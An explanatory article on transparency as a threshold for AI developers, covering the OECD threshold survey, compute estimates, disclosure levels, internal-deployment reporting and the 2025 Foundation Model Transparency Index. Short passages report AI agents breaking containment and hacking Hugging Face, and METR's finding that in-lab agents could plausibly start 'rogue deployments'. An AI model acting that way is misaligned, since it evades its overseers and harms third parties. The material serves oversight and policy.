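# Transparency as a threshold for AI developers: levels of disclosure and how to measure them

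## How did transparency come to be proposed as a threshold?

A threshold, in AI governance, is a point fixed in advance at which a rule or a further measure takes effect. Governments and companies use thresholds because AI models vary widely, and it makes little sense to test a small translation model in the same way as the most capable systems. Most thresholds are based on a property of the model, such as the computing power used to train it or the dangerous things it can do. A transparency threshold is based on the developer's conduct and is set at a certain level of disclosure, meaning what the developer tells the public, a regulator, a customer or an assessor, and in how much detail.

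In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked experts and the public what thresholds for advanced AI should look like. Three people answered that the level of transparency could serve as one.

### Four kinds of threshold

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reported the OECD's results. They gave their respondents definitions of four kinds:

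- A training compute threshold counts the operations that go into training a model. The EU AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 operations to pick out general-purpose models with systemic risk.
- A capability threshold looks at what a model can do, together with the safeguards that would be adequate for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction.
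- A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The clearest examples come from outside AI: the US aviation regulator allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours, a figure that appears in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.
- A red line rules out a capability whatever the safeguards. Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024 that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

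People use these terms inconsistently. OpenAI has used "risk thresholds" for what others would call capability thresholds, and the OECD's announcement used the same term for all types of threshold. Some people also leave safeguards out of the definition of a capability threshold and treat them as the response to crossing it. The OECD added that many more types could exist and that they need not be based on properties of the model, which allows for a threshold based on the developer.

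### The trouble with compute

Regulators adopted compute thresholds early because developers can estimate compute before training starts, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But regulators care about harm, which compute indicates only indirectly. One consultation respondent called it "a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". Better training methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. It can also be wrong from the start. If it is too low, too many harmless models face extra reporting, and if it is too high, it covers almost no models. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, the post that launched the consultation, acknowledged that some people found the existing levels somewhat arbitrary. It also noted that some policy documents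 seem to treat compute as a stopgap until there is a way to specify and measure capabilities directly.

A second problem, clearer since 2024, is that outsiders often misjudge how much compute a model was trained with. After the writer Ethan Mollick published an article on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic told him that the model would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Mollick's correction, reproduced in Willison, 2025). In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

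The 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below it.

The reaction on the forum LessWrong gives some idea of how outside estimates go wrong. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news bad for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A commenter there, Vladimir_Nesov, had previously guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations, based on assumptions about chips, number formats and the profit margin on serving the model. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov cut the hardware estimate from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000 and attributed part of the error to a wrong guess about the number format. Nesov also noted that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26 operations, and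 that the damage to compute-based agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need. These are fair qualifications, but a careful estimator working from public information still had to roughly halve the hardware estimate after one sentence from the developer.

Newer measures also depend on what labs disclose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before later training shapes its behaviour. A lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and remarked that labs rarely share such data. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic conceded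 that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs and offered three measurements to help with that, including one on how it allocates compute.

A compute threshold is formally about a model, but outsiders can apply it with confidence only if the developer discloses how much compute went into the model. This is probably the best argument for looking at disclosure directly, but it is a reconstruction. The reasons of the three people who proposed transparency in 2024 are not on record, and they wrote two years before Kaplan.

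### The 2024 survey and consultation

The OECD's *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024, and 45 participants gave free-text answers to six questions. The third question asked whether thresholds not tied to compute would be valuable, and which ones. Two analysts then sorted the answers into categories and counted them.

Capability thresholds came up most often, with 19 participants mentioning them. Fourteen mentioned deployment context and the number of users reached, 13 mentioned risk thresholds, and 11 mentioned the autonomy of AI systems. Six stressed data quality, five suggested thresholds based on economic impact, and three named the level of transparency. Schuett and colleagues give the transparency suggestion half a sentence, and the published record does not include what level the three had in mind, whether it applied to the model or the company,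 or what should happen when the threshold was reached. Their later discussion of other types of threshold omits transparency from its examples but includes algorithmic efficiency (two mentions) and interactions between multiple AI agents (one mention). That list is explicitly open-ended, so the omission should not be read as a rejection.

The expert survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024. The organisers invited 379 people, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). None of the statements asked about transparency as a metric, but several bear on it:

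| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Thresholds should be verifiable by external actors | 1.56 |
| Training compute should not be used alone to judge a risk unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should rest on other factors | 0.94 |
| Companies should make it public if they exceed any threshold | 0.81 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should rest on training compute | 0.28 |

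The first of these, that outsiders should get the information they need to check whether a system has exceeded the threshold, had the highest mean of all 98 statements. Experts therefore agreed most with a demand for disclosure, but as a way to check a limit on compute, capability or risk. A respondent could give that statement a 2 and still think it a bad idea to measure disclosure itself. Schuett and colleagues add that it remains unclear what information outsiders would need. They expect it to include a system card (the report a developer publishes with a model on its testing, risks and safeguards), the results of risk assessments, and details of the mitigations and thresholds.

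The 0.94 for "other factors" shows that experts were open to further kinds of threshold, but it is only weak support for one based on transparency. The examples in that statement were the number and type of users, the deployment context and the release strategy.

The 0.81 for publicity is lower than the scores for related statements about notifying officials. Respondents wanted companies to notify an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04) when a model exceeds a capability threshold. For red lines, the figures were 1.35 and 1.26. The statements differ in scope, so the comparison is rough, but experts seem to have supported telling an official body more strongly than telling the public. Anyone designing a transparency threshold would have to decide whether a confidential report to a regulator counts towards it.

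Support for quantitative thresholds was lukewarm, and 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest such share in the survey. This slightly helps the case for a transparency threshold, because transparency has no natural unit. Such a threshold could be a list of required items with no total score.

The experts disagreed most about whether some thresholds should rest on training compute, which had the highest standard deviation of the 98 statements (0.97). Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute even to select systems for a closer look (-0.17), while other respondents leaned in favour (0.79). In the consultation, 26 participants thought compute should complement other thresholds, and only 3 thought it was sufficient alone.

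Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative", which seems right. Only 116 experts finished the survey, and every question was optional. Among those who gave their details, about 61% lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France, and 21.6% worked in the private sector. The experts came from the OECD's own network and a set of well-cited AI researchers, so they are not a random sample. Respondents were not asked whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, which may have made them more inclined to want them. The consultation was open to anyone who came across it and logged in, and at least three people took part in both exercises. Three mentions out of 45 in a group like that show that the idea occurred to some people, but not how many others would support it.

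### Trigger, gate or exemption

A regulator that still wanted to use the suggestion would have to decide what happens at the threshold. There are at least three possibilities, none of them from the OECD paper. Suppose a checklist has 40 indicators, each a defined item of disclosure that a scorer marks as met, partly met or unmet. The pass mark is 30, and a developer meets 25.

If the threshold works as a trigger, too little disclosure brings more scrutiny. The regulator sends questions or inspectors, and the developer's model stays on the market in the meantime. Survey respondents were moderately willing to use compute in a similar way, to select systems for a closer look (0.68). Mistakes do fairly little harm here, since at worst a careful but reticent company undergoes an inspection it did not need.

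If the threshold works as a gate, a developer that is five indicators short has to meet five more before it can launch the model, or before a particular customer will buy it. This gives developers a much stronger incentive to disclose, but it also makes mistakes in the checklist more serious. A developer might have good reasons to withhold some items, such as the details of a test for biological weapons, and the checklist would have to allow for that.

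Under an exemption, by contrast, a developer that discloses enough is released from other duties. Our developer, at 25, would keep its ordinary obligations, such as a yearly audit, but at 30 it would no longer need the audit. The closest parallel in the survey is a risk threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable and a company needs no further mitigations. Experts liked this idea (0.91). The important difference is that low risk is a reason to ask less of a company, while a high level of disclosure is compatible with any level of risk. A developer could describe a very dangerous model fully and honestly and so avoid the duties that the danger calls for. An exemption therefore seems defensible only for duties meant to extract information, since disclosure can replace those.

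### A scale that runs the other way

Whichever role it plays, a transparency threshold marks a level below which concern begins. The usual thresholds work in the opposite direction. More compute, capability or risk is grounds for concern, so the survey defined a threshold as a point *above* which further mitigations are necessary.

This changes the meaning of silence. When a developer says nothing about its training compute, outsiders do not know which side of a compute threshold it is on, and they fall back on guesses like Nesov's. When a developer says nothing at all, its level of public disclosure is not in doubt. It is zero. A transparency threshold is thus unusually easy to apply to the least cooperative companies, which are the ones that other thresholds handle worst. (A scorer still has to judge whether what the more talkative companies disclose is true.)

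The drawback is that this measure is unrelated to danger. A student who releases a tiny model without documentation would fall below the threshold, and so would a secretive frontier developer (a company building the most capable general-purpose models). A separate criterion is therefore needed to determine which developers are scored, and it could well be compute, despite its faults.

People may confuse a transparency threshold with a more familiar arrangement, in which developers must disclose information once they reach a compute threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is an example of the familiar kind. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers that reach a certain level of compute must publish information about their models, and those that also have large revenues must publish more. Under a transparency threshold, a developer's disclosure instead determines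 whether it faces an inspection, receives a permission or has a lighter set of duties.

The same analysis notes that the bill set no standards for the disclosures. Developers had to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the process includes no check on whether the explanation reaches some level. A duty of this kind can also fail to apply when outsiders most want information. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said the episode did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

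The two arrangements can work in sequence, with compute selecting the developers and their disclosure deciding what happens next. Someone would still have to know which developers are over the compute line, which is the problem seen in Kaplan's figures. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department's recommendations on who the law covers must take into account whether parties other than the developer can verify that a developer is covered.

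## What would a level of disclosure consist of?

A level of disclosure has at least four dimensions: what the developer discloses, in how much detail, to whom, and when. An indicator such as "Discloses its safety tests" specifies only the first. A developer could disclose one sentence or a full dataset, to everyone or to one official, before training starts or six months after launch. A score of 25 out of 40 indicators therefore means little until someone has decided what counts as meeting each one.

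### The four dimensions

Possible disclosures fall roughly into six groups: the inputs to training (such as compute and data), the model's properties, risk assessments, safeguards, the developer's internal use of its models, and incidents. A developer can be open about one of these without being open about the others. For example, developers routinely publish benchmark scores when they release a model. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and its coalition partners wrote to the US Senate in September that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

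Disclosures range in detail from a conclusion without evidence ("we tested for this and found no cause for concern"), through a summary, then an account of methods and results, to the underlying data. The post *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* asks for a report near the detailed end of this range, with all the significant non-public information that would help a reader estimate current and near-future risk. The report would not need to make a specific claim about how high the risk is.

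The usual recipients of disclosure are the public, a regulator, vetted researchers and an auditor. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) adds other developers, who might revise their own safety levels when they learn of a new capability or risk. These recipients can't be ranked on a single scale. A regulator, unlike a researcher, can order a company to act, but the researcher may be quicker to notice a flawed test.

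A restricted recipient must also be able to keep the information confidential. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sorts its information into six confidentiality levels (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. Even so, METR's *Updates* page lists two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

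The moments that matter for disclosure include before training, during training, before internal use, at release and afterwards. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model at all. Even disclosure on release day may be too late. Transformer quotes Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose new capabilities closer to the time they notice them. METR's January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that labs, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

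### Two developers and one number

Suppose that developer A publishes a short summary on all six subjects on release day. Developer B publishes nothing, but it gives its regulator the full methods and data of its biological tests, weeks before its own staff start using the model. A scorer rates each from 0 to 3 on every dimension:

| | Range of subjects | Detail | Recipients | Timing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
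| Developer A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Developer B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

A and B tie if all four dimensions count equally. Counting detail double puts B ahead by 11 to 9, and counting recipients double puts A ahead by the same score. Their ranking therefore depends on the weights, which depend on the purpose of the disclosure. A's disclosure would be more useful to a journalist comparing companies, while B's would be more useful to an official who may have to stop a dangerous internal deployment. One developer ranks above another under any set of weights only if it scores at least as high on all four dimensions and higher on at least one with a nonzero weight.

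Even four numbers are a simplification, because a developer can treat each subject differently. It might tell the public very little about its safeguards and the regulator a great deal. A complete description would need a grid of six subjects, four recipients and five moments, with a grade of detail in each of the 120 cells. Scoring every cell would be tedious, but a rule can cover only the few that matter for its purpose, such as disclosure of the methods and results of biological tests to the regulator before internal use. The EU's documentation form for general-purpose models partly does this by marking which recipient each item is for.

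### Before and during training

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to be open with the public about how they did so, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighed the benefit to society. They would still share the details they withheld with trusted actors such as their home governments.

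*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses eight items that a company could share before a large training run.

| Item | Use to outsiders | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Evaluators and security agencies can plan their work | Rivals learn about release dates and may try to beat them |
| Expected compute | Governments know whether the run will cross a compute threshold | Rivals can infer performance and costs |
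| Description of the training data, including any biological sequences and steps against data poisoning | Governments can judge specific risks, such as biological capabilities | Exclusive data gives a company an advantage |
| Expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold | Governments can prepare, and compare the forecast with the result | Rivals can infer performance and costs |
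| Plans for monitoring the model during training | The public gets some reassurance that the company would notice surprises | Details could point to security weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Governments know that nobody is running a secret project on their territory | Rivals can infer costs, and attackers learn where to look |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Governments can see where a company needs help | Details could help attackers |
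| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Evaluators can prepare, and outsiders can spot thin testing | Hardly any, since companies tend to publish this later anyway |

Belfield gives a fairly definite answer for two of the eight items. A company could name its testers publicly. It could also tell the public that its security measures are good enough to meet its commitments, and tell the government which measures it has taken and where it stands on a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND. For five of the other items, Belfield concludes that someone must weigh the costs and benefits. This is a modest result for a paper on what to share with whom, although Belfield offers it as a starting point for discussion. Belfield argues convincingly that the paperwork would be a small burden, because a company planning a frontier training run already has all this information.

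The paper's most interesting idea is to check whether a developer's disclosed figures are consistent with each other. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, imply that the length of a training run, its compute, the size of the dataset and the expected capabilities should fit together. Outsiders can have more confidence in each figure if they do, and they can ask about any mismatch.

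All four figures come from the same company, so the check would catch carelessness more reliably than a well-prepared lie. It also needs a fairly stable relation between compute and capability, which keeps changing as training methods improve. Comparing a company's promises with what it later does seems more reliable. If a company names its outside testers before training and promises them eight weeks, the testers will know afterwards whether they got eight weeks.

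### Reasons for keeping something back

The two exceptions in the Seoul commitments concern information hazards and trade secrets. An information hazard is true information that can cause harm when it spreads, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. A trade secret is information whose value to a company depends on rivals not having it.

Information hazards and trade secrets should go to different recipients. An information hazard should go only to people who will keep it secure and not misuse it. That might include a competitor with good security, which may face the same danger in its own models. A trade secret can go to almost anyone except a competitor. Competition law is another reason to keep trade secrets from competitors. Belfield notes that companies may run into antitrust trouble if they share sensitive commercial information privately with each other, while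 telling the public or a government should not cause any.

Trade secrets also tend to lose their value over time. A planned release date, for example, is worth nothing to a rival once the model is out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests that a company could tell auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. Delay helps less with a biological hazard, which may last for decades. Some secrets are hardly worth keeping because outsiders can infer them. Belfield points out that a one-gigawatt cluster only makes economic sense for a frontier training run and that satellites can often see its power supply.

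In a mixed case, the harm comes from how competitors react. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publishes figures showing that it has moved much of its compute to internal AI research, rivals may feel compelled to do the same. The researchers would therefore give the public such figures only in a normalised or high-level form, or keep them to confidential reports.

Companies also want to avoid embarrassment, which is a less respectable motive. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a confidential report limits the damage to a company's reputation but does not stop a regulator from disliking what it reads. They believe that developers still benefit from finding problems early. This seems optimistic for a company in a close race, and they concede that pressure to publish can discourage a developer from looking too hard for problems.

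### Models that the public cannot use

Most of Belfield's items concern a model that will eventually be released. But a developer may also use a model internally for months, to write code, generate training data or run experiments, and outsiders may not know that it exists. METR set out its views in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* in June 2025, and its pilot in early 2026 showed how much four companies would share in practice.

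METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a process in which information passed through three tiers, with less of it at each. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR test their strongest in-house models and read the models' raw chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers). They also gave METR non-public information about capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and METR then wrote a public report on all four.

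At the end, METR published its conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them highly robust.

METR acknowledges that this access came with limits on what it reported. Any company could have silently left the pilot before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise information that concerned them. METR noted this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without saying so. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies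 disclose to the assessor and to the public.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, whose writer had just run a months-long process of this sort, makes the related complaint that evaluators have to justify in advance everything they want to publish under current norms. The default could instead be that companies have to justify each redaction. Two rules could list the same recipients and items and still produce very different public reports, depending on which side has to justify its decisions.

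Charnock and colleagues come closer to a list that a scorer could use. They put 15 questions to developers about internal models, on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and single out four that would reveal a lot at little cost:

- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public models in relevant domains?
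- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of the changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a high-level report, and regulators or evaluators a more detailed one, every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes first. They have not yet settled what counts as significant. They also admit that outsiders without access to the models and the surrounding infrastructure would struggle to verify a report's contents.

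### Quarterly filings on automated research

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) reports on a framework from ARI that would give the US government a closer look at how companies use AI to develop new models. ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), contains a scheme of this kind, modelled on the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator.

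Each covered developer would file a confidential report every quarter on the automation of its AI research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI treats this subject separately because automated research could speed up every other risk until capabilities advance faster than the government updates its standards. It also argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, and that companies currently hold the evidence on whether AI can accelerate its own development and have reasons to keep it private.

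ARI wants the filings to be based on measures that an auditor can recompute, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a human examines. If agents made 1,000 changes to a codebase in a week and staff examined 50, the share examined would be 5%, and an auditor could check that against the logs. Companies' own estimates, such as how many researcher-hours the AI replaced, would only supplement these measures.

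Anthropic's voluntary disclosure in September 2026 covered automation, agent oversight and safety spending, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026). *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the headline figure was the share of research and development that AI "leads", which Anthropic put at over a quarter. Two companies could easily disagree about what it means for an AI to lead a project.

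Under ARI's proposal, the public would see little of the filings. ARI would require public summaries for only one of its four categories, the one covering safety, evaluation and oversight, which it considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The government would also publish an annual report with combined figures, and exemptions from freedom-of-information law would protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries across all of their categories. Both proposals ask for reports about four times a year, but they differ considerably in who would receive the information.

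A filing could lead the regulator to examine the developer or tighten its reporting duties. Knowingly false statements would lead to penalties, but a truthful disclosure alone never would. This resembles using a transparency threshold as a trigger, except that the regulator would inspect a developer because of what it disclosed rather than because of a lack of disclosure.

ARI still relies on a compute threshold to determine who has to file. A developer would be covered if it had trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold at fixed intervals and eventually move to a definition based on capabilities.

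### An example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives novices no meaningful help with making a biological weapon. This is a risk claim, a statement about how dangerous the model is. The evidence is an uplift study, a randomised trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not. The figures below are invented.

At the lowest level, the developer publishes a single sentence: "Our tests found that the model does not meaningfully help novices create biological weapons." This is safe to publish but almost impossible to check, because the developer does not explain what "meaningfully" means, who the novices were, or whether the model's refusals were switched off. If the refusals were on, the tests may have measured the safeguards more than the model's knowledge.

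In a summary, the developer explains that 60 people without laboratory training attempted harmless stand-in tasks, half using the model and half using only a search engine. It adds that the model did not refuse requests and that the two groups did about equally well. The developer can publish this safely too. Readers can now question the study's design, but they have to trust the developer's claim that the groups did about equally well.

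Methods and results would include how participants were recruited, the time limit, the scoring rule, the difference the developer had decided in advance to call meaningful, and the numbers. With the model, 9 of 30 people (30%) finished the tasks, and without it, 7 of 30 (23%) did, a difference of about 7 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly -16 to +29 points, so the trial is compatible with a model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success. The trial found no significant difference, which is a much weaker result than finding no meaningful help, and nobody could have known this from the summary.

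Something similar happened with OpenAI's earlier model, o1-preview. An independent analyst quoted in Transformer praised OpenAI for sharing its biological tests at all. But the analyst could not tell from those multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

Most of this third grade can be published, because group sizes and success rates do not help an attacker. The exact tasks might, because a list of the steps where novices got stuck, or where the model helped most, would show an attacker where to concentrate. The public version could name broad types of task, and the developer could give the list only to a regulator or vetted assessor. Charnock and colleagues draw a similar line for safeguards. They say that general methods for training a model to behave well will usually not reveal specific weaknesses, but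 the details of a particular monitoring system or classifier could. The STREAM standard covers what companies should share to show that their chemical and biological evaluations are rigorous. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

The underlying data would consist of the full task instructions, the participants' conversations with the model, their laboratory notes, and the prompts testers used to draw out the model's best answers. A specialist could use this material to rescore the trial and judge whether the stand-in tasks resemble the real ones. (The proposed AI Assurance Levels are a separate, four-grade scale for how much confidence an audit can give.) The material should go only to recipients with both biological expertise and strong security, such as a government institute or a vetted assessor.

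Who should be told also depends on the result. If the trial had found a large effect, attackers would learn even from the summary which model to steal or jailbreak, while officials and biosecurity experts would need to know at once, as Transformer argues. But a developer that publishes full results after every reassuring trial and a single sentence after the others reveals the bad news by the change in format. To avoid this, it would have to decide what to publish before it knows the result.

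## How is a developer's overall transparency scored?

The best-known attempt to score a developer's disclosure with one number is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other US universities launched in October 2023. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large models that people can adapt to many uses. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team said it hoped the index would also guide policymakers towards effective regulation.

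The index consists of 100 indicators, and a company's score is the number it fully meets, with no partial credit. Only public information counts, so Developer B in the earlier example, which told its regulator a great deal but told the public nothing, would score zero.

### How the 2025 edition worked

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe a process that took them about a year:

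1. They defined the indicators. Each has a definition, criteria for awarding the point and a sample answer. In 2025, 34 indicators were upstream (the data, labour, compute and money that go into a model), 30 concerned the model itself (its properties, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release), and 36 were downstream (its use, the rules for using it, and monitoring after release). An advisory board and outside researchers reviewed the draft. One of the reviewers was Nathan Lambert, who had criticised the first edition in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023).
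2. They chose the companies. They contacted 23 developers, of which seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The team then added six companies that had not agreed to write a report but seemed too important to leave out, such as Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.
3. They gathered the information. The seven participants had four to six weeks to answer each indicator, and they could publish things for the first time in their answers. For the other six, the team searched the companies' websites, papers and model documentation. It also gave an AI agent the same task. On average, the agent found something that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed something that they had found on eight.
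4. They scored the answers. Two team members independently marked every company on every indicator, which made 1,300 pairs of marks. They agreed on 89.4% of them and settled the other 138 by discussion.
5. They let the companies reply. Each company received its provisional marks, with reasons, and had a week to give a first response. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average at this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

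### An easy point and a hard one

Under indicator 64, a developer earns a point for disclosing the model's terms of use. A link to the terms of service or the licence is enough, as long as it is clear what the document covers. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM links to the terms of its own platform, an open-source licence and the terms of several outside distributors. IBM and the other 12 companies all got the point, which is unsurprising because published terms also help a company defend itself in court.

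Indicator 46 covers train-test overlap, which is how much of the material in a test was also in the model's training data. A model that was trained on the test questions may do well from memory, so high overlap makes a test result less impressive. As Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, people who design tests often put them online, where developers may collect them for training data. Outsiders often can't check for overlap because many developers do not release their training data.

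To get the point, a developer must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes and explain in general terms how it measured the overlap. The sample answer covers four tests, with overlaps between 1.6% and 9%, and refers to a method that looks for matching runs of words. On a strict reading, a developer that published results on 20 tests but reported the overlap for only 19 would not get the point.

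IBM answered that it had not measured the overlap for its Granite 3 models but would do so for Granite 4. No developer, including IBM, got the point. The indicator is hard to meet mainly because a developer has to measure the overlap before it has anything to disclose. But Zhang and colleagues' 2025 version of the paper lists five models with published overlap figures and methods, and the researchers obtained information on three more by contacting developers.

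### Scores in 2025

In 2023, the team scored ten companies, and the average was 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024, when 14 companies were scored on the same indicators. It then fell to 40.7 in 2025. The table gives all 13 scores for 2025. Its last column covers the ten indicators on risks and on the safeguards built into a model, including measures against theft.

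| Company | Model | Weights | Author of the report | Score (of 100) | Risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 | 5 |
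| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 | 0 |

(In one passage, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

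Wan and colleagues divide the companies into three groups. The top three average 78, the seven from Anthropic to Alibaba average 36, and the last three average 15. The top three all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so have more use for this information than ordinary consumers do.

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, but its answers on training concern Granite 3.0 8B, which is not a frontier model. Training it took 5.66 × 10^23 operations, about an eighteenth of the EU's compute threshold, and cost about $10 million. The five companies in the table that belong to the Frontier Model Forum scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little to gain from ranking very high.

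Companies disclosed least about the following topics:

- the size and composition of their training data (15% of the available points, with eight companies getting none)
- how much people use the model and for what (25%)
- compute, including energy and water (26%)
- the model's users and the products built on it (29%)

The developers did best on safeguards for customers who build on the model (75%) and on acceptable use policies and the release process (69% each). Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run took, so outsiders would have to estimate it for the other 11, as they did for Claude.

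Google said it did not disclose its compute because exact figures, together with other details, could expose trade secrets and help attackers. Wan and colleagues are sceptical of structural explanations, because IBM met all 34 upstream indicators while Midjourney and Mistral met none, and they attribute most of the difference to the companies' own choices. This is partly right, but IBM also had less to lose, since a rival learns little of value from how a small, cheap model was built when anyone can download its weights.

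Open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, published for anyone to use) did not guarantee a high score. The five developers with open weights averaged 50, while the other eight averaged 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. The other three developers with open weights, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, and Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. The company Writer had the second-highest score without releasing its weights.

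The 2025 edition came out on 9 December 2025 and is the latest on the project's website. Wan and colleagues republished it as a journal article in 2026. The team evidently plans another edition, since it predicts that EU law will increase disclosure about training data in the 2026 index.

### The fall from 58 to 41

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a drop of 17 points in a year, but much of that drop has causes other than developers becoming less transparent.

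Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some indicators became stricter. Under the old criteria, a company could get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

The set of companies also changed. Nine appear in both editions, and their scores fell by only five or six points on average. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, so they account for about half of the fall.

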